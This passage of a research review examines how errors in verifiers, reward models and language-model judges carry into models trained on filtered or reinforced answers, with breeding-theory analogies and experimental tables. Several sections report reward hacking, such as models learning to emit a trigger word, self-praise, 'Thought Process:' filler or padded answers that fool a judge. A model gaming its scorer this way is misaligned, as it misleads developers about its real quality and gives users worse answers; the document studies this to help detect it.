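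Zhou and colleagues built three training sets of 1,300 programs each from these programs. Training on programs that passed every test raised held-out accuracy by 5.15 percentage points. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points. The third set required only valid syntax and excluded fully correct programs, and training on it lowered accuracy by 0.10 points.

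To isolate precision, they then built a set of 1,300 correct programs and replaced some of them with failing programs for the same problems. They repeated the training with 23 random seeds. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision | Measured gain (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
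| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The fit is very close. It also held on 320 of the test problems that Zhou and colleagues added after settling their analysis, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the gain can't be proportional to precision for every kind of wrong answer. The programs that passed at least half the tests were all incorrect, so their precision was zero, yet training on them raised accuracy by 2.11 points. A model can evidently learn something useful from a nearly correct program, so the proportional rule may apply only when the false passes are about as uninformative as those in this experiment.

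### False passes and missed correct answers

Zhou and colleagues next compared false passes, where the filter accepts a failing program, with false rejections, where it misses a correct one. Each training set contained 944 programs, with the same number for every problem. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with failing ones lowered held-out accuracy by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs from the filter and filling the set from the rest changed accuracy by only −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.74 to +0.63). When they split a 25% error budget equally between the two kinds of error, accuracy fell by 0.87 points, close to the 0.79 expected from the false passes alone.

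A follow-up experiment tested whether false passes hurt only by taking the place of correct programs. Removing a quarter of the programs without replacing them lowered performance by 0.91 points, while replacing them with failing programs lowered it by 2.17. Replacing them with copies of the remaining correct programs caused no measurable drop. This suggests that the failing programs did some harm of their own.

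The result for missed answers depends on those training sets containing no false passes. Missing correct answers does little harm only if precision stays the same. If f = 0, every accepted answer is correct whatever the value of t. But if f = 0.2 and t falls from 0.9 to 0.45, precision at p = 0.3 falls from 66% to 49%.

### How far the proportional rule resembles R = ρ²S

Both rules multiply a gain by a constant factor to account for errors. The breeder's equation multiplies the score gain by reliability, and Zhou and colleagues' rule multiplies the gain from a fully correct training set by precision, so a reliability or precision of 0.5 halves the gain.

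But precision and reliability can differ widely. Suppose a filter has f = 0 on a problem with p = 0.3. If t falls from 1 to 0.25, as when three quarters of the correct answers are hidden, reliability drops from 1 to 0.19. Precision stays at 100% and the realized gain at 70 points. A developer who judged this filter by ρ² would wrongly expect most of the gain to disappear.

The rules also differ in where the gain reaches zero. Selection adds nothing when precision equals p, because random picks would be just as good, but under the proportional rule the gain reaches zero only when precision is zero. The starting model solved about 20% of held-out problems, so a training set with a precision of 0.25 may be little better than the model's unfiltered answers. Training on that set still brought a gain of 1.89 points, some of which may therefore come from the additional training and not from selection.

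R measures the quality of the kept answers, while Zhou and colleagues measured a trained model's accuracy on new problems. Their result supports a constant conversion rate between the two in one setting, but that rate depends on the model and the training method.

### When rejecting correct answers is costly

Zhou and colleagues kept the number of programs for each problem fixed. But an ordinary filter that rejects many correct answers may leave some problems with no answers, and these tend to be the hard ones.

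Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues found this effect with tests written by a language model (*Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, 2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 programs that had each passed one to four tests, along with other data. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the model's accuracy by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. The stricter filters also removed a disproportionate share of hard problems. In a separate comparison, models trained on sets with more hard problems scored 6 points higher on average, even when the solutions were loosely checked.

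Accepting programs that failed some tests improved results by 2 to 4 points when the tests were thorough, but made results worse when the tests were basic. Correct solutions still outperformed incorrect ones by 3 points when the mix of problems was the same. A developer therefore has to weigh the precision of a stricter filter against the problems it removes.

An average value of t can hide this loss of problems. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluated checkers that language models had written for agent tasks. Checkers that rejected every answer to their task accounted for 88% to 96% of all false rejections. A set of checkers could have an average t of 0.7 because each one rejects 30% of correct answers, or because 30% of them accept nothing and the rest accept every correct answer. In the second case, drawing more samples can't recover the tasks whose checkers accept nothing.

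### More sampling with a strict filter

Extra samples can help when the filter is precise. Zhou and colleagues sampled either 8 or 32 programs per APPS problem and kept 900 programs for training in each case. Going from 8 to 32 samples added 1.62 points with the filter that required every test to pass. With the filter for partly correct programs, it added 0.31 points, indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the partial one with 32 by 1.78 points.

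The contrast is sharper than most developers would see, because the partial filter was designed to reject fully correct programs. When Zhou and colleagues let a similar filter accept them too, the strict filter's lead in the original comparison was only 0.98 points. The strict filter's gain is still compatible with Rao and colleagues' warning about large numbers of samples. Late passes on hard problems are suspect only if the filter accepts a meaningful share of wrong answers, and few wrong answers pass a full set of hidden tests.

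### Three rounds of game generation

In Zhou and colleagues' other main experiment, a model turned short descriptions into complete projects for Godot, a game engine. They first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects. In each round, the current model wrote eight projects per description, and a strict filter kept only those that launched without errors. They then retrained the original model on the reference projects and those that passed the filter.

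On 25 held-out descriptions from four unfamiliar types of game, the share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2% over three rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved, from 3.5% to 17.0%.

The first round's gain disappeared when the filter was more lenient. This filter checked only that the engine could open the project and exit. It accepted 887 of the first 888 projects, though only 73 launched cleanly. Both t and f were therefore close to 1, and the formula predicts almost no gain from selection in that case. Of the 67 projects kept for training, 54 were broken, and the trained model's launch rate was 8.6%, no better than before training.

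Precision didn't account for all the differences between training sets. In another comparison, training on 67 projects from a later model raised the launch rate to 22.4%, compared with 13.6% for 67 projects from the first model. Every project in both sets had launched cleanly, so the later ones must have been better in some way the filter didn't measure.

A clean launch is also an incomplete measure of quality. Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether the projects followed their descriptions. The number that both launched and followed their descriptions rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, a real improvement but much smaller than the rise in launches. Among projects that launched, the share that followed their descriptions fell from about 57% to 34%.

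### Why missed answers matter more in reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves out wrongly rejected answers, but reinforcement learning can train the model against them. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely, so a correct answer marked as wrong becomes less likely.

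Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 50 APPS problems, introducing either false passes or false rejections at a rate of 25%. The model's answers during training averaged 0.696 on the original tests with no added errors, 0.629 with false passes and 0.608 with false rejections. False rejections were at least as harmful as false passes, the reverse of the result for filtering. The difference was in the same direction on held-out problems, but it was too uncertain to show which error does more harm.

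This is partly because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. With accurate checking, 48.8% of groups were like this, but with false rejections only 14.1% were. Many groups contained only correct answers, and false rejections trained the model away from some of those answers. False passes had no effect on such groups.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a general rule for GRPO using equations that biologists use for natural selection. In their model, learning goes in the right direction whenever t is greater than f, and a smaller difference only slows it down. Precision has no separate effect. Their experiments with programming tasks confirmed that learning reverses when t falls below f. However, Gupta and Joshi note that false passes did more damage than false rejections at the same t − f. With t − f = 0.3, accuracy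 reached 14.6% when most errors were false passes and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% without errors.

The two models had different success rates, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result. The more harmful error may be the one that affects more answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a 25% false rejection rate changes 17.5% of all verdicts, while a 25% false positive rate changes only 7.5%. If 20% are correct, the same error rates change 5% and 20% of verdicts.

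Reinforcement learning can tolerate considerable random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers. Average scores stayed within 1 point of normal training when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped sharply. Reversing a whole group reverses its update, so at a rate of 20% the correct updates still outnumber the reversed ones by four to one. Errors on individual answers did more damage, lowering scores by about 4 points at a rate of 10%.

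Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a model can learn to exploit the errors matters more than the overall error rate. They describe an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another study they reviewed, a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

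## Does the trained model inherit the scorer's errors?

A trained model inherits a scorer's systematic errors but mostly not its one-off errors, so part of the model's higher score comes from habits the scorer overrates rather than from better answers. Researchers have rarely measured how much of a best-of-n gain remains after fine-tuning. In two studies that allow the calculation, that share ranged from about 15% to more than 100%, depending on the judge, the selection method and the amount of training data.

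### Where the breeding analogy needs care

The trained model doesn't inherit the scorer's one-off errors. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the kept answers have in common, and wording that happened to mislead the scorer in one answer doesn't recur in the others.

This averaging works only with enough examples. Suppose half of all answers contain a feature unrelated to the score. Among 100 kept answers, the share with that feature will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points by chance. Among 10,000, it will differ by about 0.5 points. A model can therefore learn chance patterns from a small training set that it would not learn from a large one.

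A scorer's systematic errors are most like those of a breeder who wants more grain but selects corn by the weight of the whole ear. Some ears are heavier because they have thick husks, and husk thickness is heritable, unlike the effects of soil and weather. The next generation's ears will weigh more, but part of the added weight will be husk rather than grain.

### Three parts of a score

The earlier formula r = q + e put all scoring error into one term. Splitting that term gives

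r = q + a + e

where a is the systematic error and e is now only the one-off error. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, each one's share of the score gain equals its share of the score's variance.

In the earlier example with sixteen answers and ρ = 0.7, the score gain was 2.52 and the realized gain was 1.24. The table shows what happens if half the error variance is systematic, half is one-off, and the trained model reproduces everything learnable in the kept answers.

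| Part of the score | Gain in the kept answers | Trained model, same scorer | Trained model, independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Systematic error | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One-off error | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.52 | 1.88 | 1.24 |

A developer who scores the trained model's answers to new prompts with the same reward model sees a gain of 1.88, or 75% of the original score gain of 2.52. A third of that 1.88 is still error, so the drop from 2.52 corrects for only part of the noise. Reliability can therefore stand in for heritability only if all the errors are one-off, because errors that the trained model inherits make the score more heritable than quality.

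The trained model may also gain less than 1.24 in quality because some correct answers are lucky guesses, and training on them teaches no method for solving other problems.

### Correlated response and answer length

Breeders know that selecting on one trait also moves other traits that vary with it, which they call a correlated response. For a filter, the average change in any feature of the answers is

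change = i × (correlation of the feature with the score) × (standard deviation of the feature)

Suppose answers to a prompt average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 80, and length is unrelated to quality. The reward model adds 0.9 points for every 100 words above the average. The systematic error then has a standard deviation of 0.72, as in the table, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with the score. Best-of-16 lengthens the average answer by 1.77 × 0.5 × 80 = 71 words, which accounts for the 0.64 points of systematic error. A model trained on the selected answers writes about 371 words on new prompts. The reward model still scores these answers higher for their extra length, but a judge indifferent to length does not. If users find the answers padded, quality falls.

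A complete answer often takes more words than an incomplete one, so longer answers aren't always a sign of error. If length had a correlation of 0.2 with true quality, filtering with even a perfect scorer would lengthen the answers by 28 words. Only growth beyond that would come from the reward model's error.

### Evidence that trained models take on what the scorer favors

Translation offers a direct test because researchers have several automatic metrics that can both filter training data and evaluate the trained model. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2B, a small model, each on 80,000 existing translations chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three metrics. In English-to-Chinese translation, the highest score on each metric went to the model whose training data was filtered with that metric. Compared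 with random selection, filtering with xCOMET raised the model's xCOMET score by 5.3 points but raised its score on CometKiwi, another metric, by only 0.75. Filtering with CometKiwi raised the CometKiwi score by 5.2.

Filtering still improved the models in this experiment, since most metrics scored the filtered models above the random one. But metrics related to the filter shared its bias, so evaluating with a closely related metric can miss a systematic error. Pombal and colleagues filtered existing translations, so their result shows that a model can learn a scorer's biases even when it trains on text it didn't write.

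For chat models, the most visible inherited trait is length. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that best-of-16 with a reward model raised the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter model from 278 to 570 characters. The study's human annotators also preferred longer answers, so the reward model had probably learned the preference from people. Whether this is an error depends on whether true quality means what annotators choose or what is useful to readers.

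*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that changing the scorer's bias can reverse the trait the model learns. Its original scorer favored short answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43, close in size to the 0.5 in the example above. Reinforcement learning against this scorer shortened the model's answers by 35%. With three increasingly strong corrections for length, answer length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%.

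*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits a reward model's final layer so that its scores depend less on features such as length and confident tone. On human comparisons chosen because style and preference conflict, the unedited reward model, built on Mistral-7B, agreed with people 20% of the time, far below chance. After editing, it agreed 56% of the time. Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the edited model produced less wordy and less sycophantic answers, and Claude Sonnet 5, which took no part in the selection, rated their quality about the same. The wordiness had therefore come from the scorer and added little quality. Removing one bias may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimization pressure toward others.

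### Which errors a model learns

In normal training, nobody knows exactly what a scorer's systematic error is, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They write a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, the same three parts as above. A language model judge scored each answer, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessings, a certain format or self-praise.

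Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning on two sets of tasks with each of the four bonuses. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature that the bonus rewarded, and its score including the bonus rose while its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

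The model learned to exploit a rewarded feature sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers. In the instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words appeared about as often in successful answers as in failed ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise appeared more often in failed answers, and the model took until step 478 to exploit it. The correlated-response formula predicts this order because a feature spreads according to its correlation with the whole score. When a feature tends to appear in poor answers, their lower quality offsets part of its bonus. Six successful runs are too few to firmly establish the relationship.

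How hard a feature is to produce also matters. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature, it produced the special words every time but the required format in only 66% of attempts. Of all the bonuses, the model also exploited the format bonus most slowly after discovering it.

These findings suggest a limit on what one round of filtering can pass on. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, so a trick found in one answer per 100,000 would still be rare in the kept data. Length varies in every set of answers, so it is much easier to select for.

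### How much of a best-of-n gain survives fine-tuning

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of training on best-of-n output makes a model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the original model. A model that learns imperfectly will do worse.

Dubois and colleagues compared human annotators with language models imitating them by running the same procedure once with each. They started from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and measured how often the annotators preferred its answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

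| Method | Win rate, human annotators | Win rate, simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Trained on best-of-n answers | 45.7% | 41.9% |

With human annotators, the trained model kept 1.4 of the 6.4 points gained by best-of-n, or 22%. With simulated annotators, it kept 5.2 of 8.3 points, or 63%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the human result is compatible with the model keeping none of the gain or nearly all of it. The annotators were separate from the reward model that selected the responses, but they came from the population whose choices had trained it. A shared preference for longer responses could therefore have raised both gains.

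Part of the loss may come from the training itself. Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model on the answer that people had preferred in each pair, which amounts to best-of-2 with human scorers. The resulting model won 37.9% of human comparisons, 6.4 points fewer than the starting model. The small gain available from choosing between two answers evidently didn't make up for whatever harm the extra training did.

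Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) use more judges in *MBR and QE Finetuning*. They used a translation model to generate 256 German translations of each of about 30,000 English sentences, and kept the one that scored best on MetricX-XXL-QE, an automatic metric. They then trained the model on the selected translations and tested it on new sentences. The table compares the trained model's gain with the gain from running best-of-256 on those new sentences. Both gains are relative to the original model's usual translations.

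| Judge | Gain from best-of-256 | Gain after training | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XXL (scorer's family) | 2.40 | 0.73 | 30% |
| MetricX-23-c (scorer's family) | 0.18 | 0.03 | 17% |
| BLEURT | 1.23 | 0.46 | 37% |
| Comet22 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 69% |
| Comet20 | 1.42 | 1.84 | 130% |
| chrF | 0.29 | 0.79 | 272% |

The theory predicts the low survival of the gain on metrics from the scorer's own family. The best-of-256 gain on those metrics includes one-off errors, which training removes, while the gain measured by an independent judge doesn't include them. But BLEURT was also independent of this selection, and only 37% of its gain survived, so the errors can't explain the whole pattern. The chrF percentage means little because its best-of-256 gain was so small.

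A share above 100% is possible because best-of-256 picked among random samples, while the trained model used beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation. When Finkelstein and colleagues sampled from the trained model instead, its Comet20 score was 55.91, below the original model's 57.79 with beam search. The limit in *An Energy-Based Perspective* applies to a model that samples from the distribution of best-of-n answers, and beam search can do better than sampling.

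Human ratings support the direction of these results. Nine professional translators found fewer errors in best-of-256 translations than in ordinary ones (a weighted error score of 1.29 versus 1.42). They did not rate the trained model in the table. For a stronger model, already fine-tuned on human translations, training on its own selected translations lowered the error score from 1.18 to 1.10.

Finkelstein and colleagues also tried a different rule, which used BLEURT to pick the translation most similar to the other 255. This raised the Comet20 score by 1.56 points before training, but by only 0.23, or 15% as much, after training. Training the same original model on 200,000 sentences from the web raised the score by 2.15. Those sentences came from a different source, but a separate test on the stronger model varied only the number of web sentences. That model lost 0.9 points with 30,000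 of them and gained 0.5 with all 200,000. This is consistent with larger training sets averaging out more one-off errors, although more data can help for other reasons.

The same experiment provides strong evidence of inherited systematic error. Before training, using BLEURT to choose among the model's translations improved its Comet20 score by 1.56 points. After the model was trained on BLEURT's picks, choosing with BLEURT lowered the score by 2.8 points compared with beam search, while choosing with MetricX raised it by 2.0. Much of what BLEURT could still select for in the trained model's translations was apparently its own error.

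Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 256 improved the translations selected with MetricX-XXL-QE, but the model trained on the translations selected from 256 candidates was no better than the one trained on those selected from 32.

### Training judges against stronger judges

The clearest current comparisons of score gain with independent gain come from models trained with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one prompt, and a language model judge decides which criteria the answer meets. The studies below use reinforcement learning, which applies much stronger selection than one round of filtering. It draws new answers from the changing model at every step, so a feature that was rare at first can become common. The studies' figures show which errors a model can inherit but are too high to use as estimates for a single round of filtering.

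In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

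| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

These percentages resemble the noise share of the latest gains, not of the total gain. Some mistaken credits would appear as new even if the model weren't exploiting anything, because a judge's verdict can change from one answer to the next. The rise with GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of exploitation, since we wouldn't expect random errors to cause it. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise on medical questions.

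The weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's leveled off. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The two training judges had seemed much closer when grading fixed answers. Compared with medical experts' labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect. But training with GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many mistaken credits as training with GPT-OSS-120B. The same kinds of error also recurred, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion or treating an implied point as stated. A model can learn to write answers that lead the judge to make these mistakes.

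An incomplete rubric remains a problem even when the judge applies it correctly. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

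Ninety percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total. Both increased because they are correlated with coverage, which the rubric selected for. When judging without rubrics, the panel was instructed to penalize padding and false claims, which probably sharpened the contrast. But the result also shows why HealthBench may be too generous to these models, since three quarters of its own weight rewards including things.

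*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar divergence with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold scorer on separate benchmarks. On difficult medical prompts from HealthBench, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On research questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

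The size of the gap alone proves little, because one judge may be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency could not make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rose. At step 600, at most 3.1% of criteria were credited by Claude, the gold scorer, but not by GPT-4o-mini, the training judge. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore credit that GPT-4o-mini gave and Claude withheld, whereas one-off errors would have gone in both directions.

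Yang and colleagues then left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the research questions. The gap narrowed but remained large, at 38 and 30 points respectively. Random omission makes the reward for a shortcut less consistent, but according to their analysis it doesn't change the average direction of training, so the model can still learn the systematic error.

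Both scores rose together early in training, the phase most similar to a single round of filtering. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.30 by step 50, but the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the first measurement.

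## How much would the model have improved without selection?

Training on unselected answers sometimes produces half or more of the gain measured by comparing a model before and after training on filtered answers. In other cases it produces no gain or makes the model worse. A developer can measure the effect of selection by training a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers and subtracting its gain from the filtered model's gain. Only the remainder comes from selection and can be divided into selection on answer quality and selection on reward model noise.

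### An unselected control

Breeders measure the response to selection against an unselected control population. The equivalent for a language model is a random arm, which is a copy of the starting model trained on the same number of answers to the same prompts, with the answers picked at random from the same samples.

Both copies train for the same number of steps on the same prompts, and both get practice in the task format, such as finishing with an answer on its own line. The output distribution may also become sharper in both, meaning that likely words become more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Gains from these causes appear in both copies, so subtracting one copy's improvement from the other's removes them.

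Some before-and-after changes appear even without training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems without training it between tests, always picking the most likely next word. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, mostly because the server had grouped the requests differently.

### Subtracting the unselected gain

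The two arms split a reported gain as follows:

total gain = unselected gain + gain from selection

The gain without selection is the random arm's improvement over the starting model, and the gain from selection is the filtered arm's improvement over the random arm. In this invented example, score and true quality are in the same units.

| | Rise in score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered arm | 12 | 9 |
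| Random arm | 6 | 6 |
| Gain from selection | 6 | 3 |

The random arm accounts for 6 points of the reported 12-point gain, so selection produced the other 6. Without this control, noise appears to make up 25% of the gain (1 − 9/12), but it makes up 50% of the gain from selection (1 − 3/6). The scorer looked more reliable than it was because the total included improvement that didn't depend on selection.

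*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports a real case with similar proportions. Its method trains a model on the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, which receives a generated answer as a hint. The gain was 5.2 points with no filter. One filter added 2.7 points and a second added 2.3, for a total of 10.2, so about half the gain needed no selection. The unfiltered version used all the generated answers, so it may have had more training data than a random arm would.

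The same experiments suggest that the gain without selection is much smaller for ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing 75% of the unfiltered answers with wrong ones lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 5.7 points, leaving it 4.4 points below the starting model. Fine-tuning on the original unfiltered answers must therefore have gained only about 1.3 points.

Differences this small are hard to measure with one run per arm. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 250 of its own answers per round, selected by majority vote. Across three random seeds, its accuracy on competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, a standard deviation of about 2.4. If a random arm varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A filter that adds 2 or 3 points could easily appear to add nothing or twice as much.

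### Code models trained on unfiltered answers

The largest gains from fine-tuning without selection come from Zhang, Bai and colleagues' *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They had each of six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether the programs worked. The table gives first-try accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems.

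| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% |

These gains are surprising because a model should learn nothing, on average, from its own ordinary samples. Fine-tuning on an answer y moves the model in the direction ∇log p(y), where p(y) is the probability it gives that answer. Averaged over answers drawn from the model itself, the direction is

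Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. But Zhang and colleagues did not use ordinary samples. They changed the temperature and cut off unlikely words during sampling, so the training data came from an altered distribution.

According to the paper, training on truncated samples helps because code contains two kinds of position. After "if n ==", only one continuation may be right, and any chance of sampling another risks an error. At the start of a function, several approaches could work, so variety is useful. A single temperature is a compromise between the two. The training removes unlikely words almost everywhere but leaves several good options where they exist. Tuning the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct raised its accuracy to at most 43.5%, 11.8 points below the trained model.

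A further test used a sampling temperature of 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the resulting answers contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised accuracy by 5.7 points, to 48.1%, at the best settings, a gain that correct programs can hardly explain.

The main experiments had no filtered arm, so they don't show how much a filter would have added. They do show that a random arm must use the same temperature and cutoffs as the filtered arm. Otherwise, subtracting the random arm's gain removes the wrong amount.

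The share of the gain that comes from selection also depends on the measure of success. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), removing incorrect programs before a second stage of training raised first-try accuracy on three code benchmarks but only slightly changed coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many tries. Most of the gain in coverage therefore needed no correctness filter.

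### Wrong answers in a useful form

Several experiments trained models on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from a smaller model that had already been trained to reason. Training on only the incorrect solutions raised average accuracy from 30.7% to 43.8%, a larger gain than training on all of them produced.

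A larger student, Qwen2.5-14B, learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Its accuracy was 50.0% after training on all the teacher's solutions, 50.3% after training on only the incorrect ones and 53.5% after training on only the correct ones. Selecting only correct solutions therefore added about 3.5 points. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning* attributes the rest of the benefit to well-structured reasoning, which can be useful even when the final answer is wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly found that incorrect solutions from a stronger model can be better training data than solutions written by people.

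A model training on its own answers has no teacher to learn a new style from, so these gains are probably larger than ordinary filtering would produce. But they show why gains credited to selecting correct answers can have another cause. A correctness filter rejects answers that break off halfway, so it selects for complete answers as well as correct ones.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) separated the effect of keeping complete answers from the effect of keeping correct ones, in models that work with images and text. Training on a teacher's complete answers, right or wrong, gave 47.3% accuracy, which was 2.9 points better than training on all its answers and 0.8 points worse than training on only the correct ones. About four fifths of the 3.7-point gain from filtering for correct answers therefore came from completeness, which a simple format check could have selected for. The estimate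 is rough, since the 95% interval for the benefit of correctness runs from −1.6 to 3.2 points and the correct set was smaller, with 1,163 answers compared with 1,645 complete ones.

If a developer draws the random arm from all answers, the difference between it and the filtered arm includes the effect of removing incomplete answers. To measure only what the correctness check adds, the developer would have to draw the random arm from complete answers.

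### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more extreme result with reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards.

| Rewarded answers | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
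| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Containing a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

If the random reward is the control, information about correctness accounted for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the weaker rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

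Much of the MATH-500 gain came from the model writing Python code more often. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. The model could not run the code, but its answers with code were already more often correct before training. Shao and colleagues got part of this gain without training by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points compared with its default prompt.

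Researchers disagree about how random rewards strengthen such habits. GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, so random rewards should raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a word's probability. They calculate that clipping stops the random updates from canceling out and favors words the model already tends to write. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

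*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains. It attributes them to the starting model's accuracy, since an accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Shao and colleagues had already objected to explanations of this kind on the grounds that if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too.

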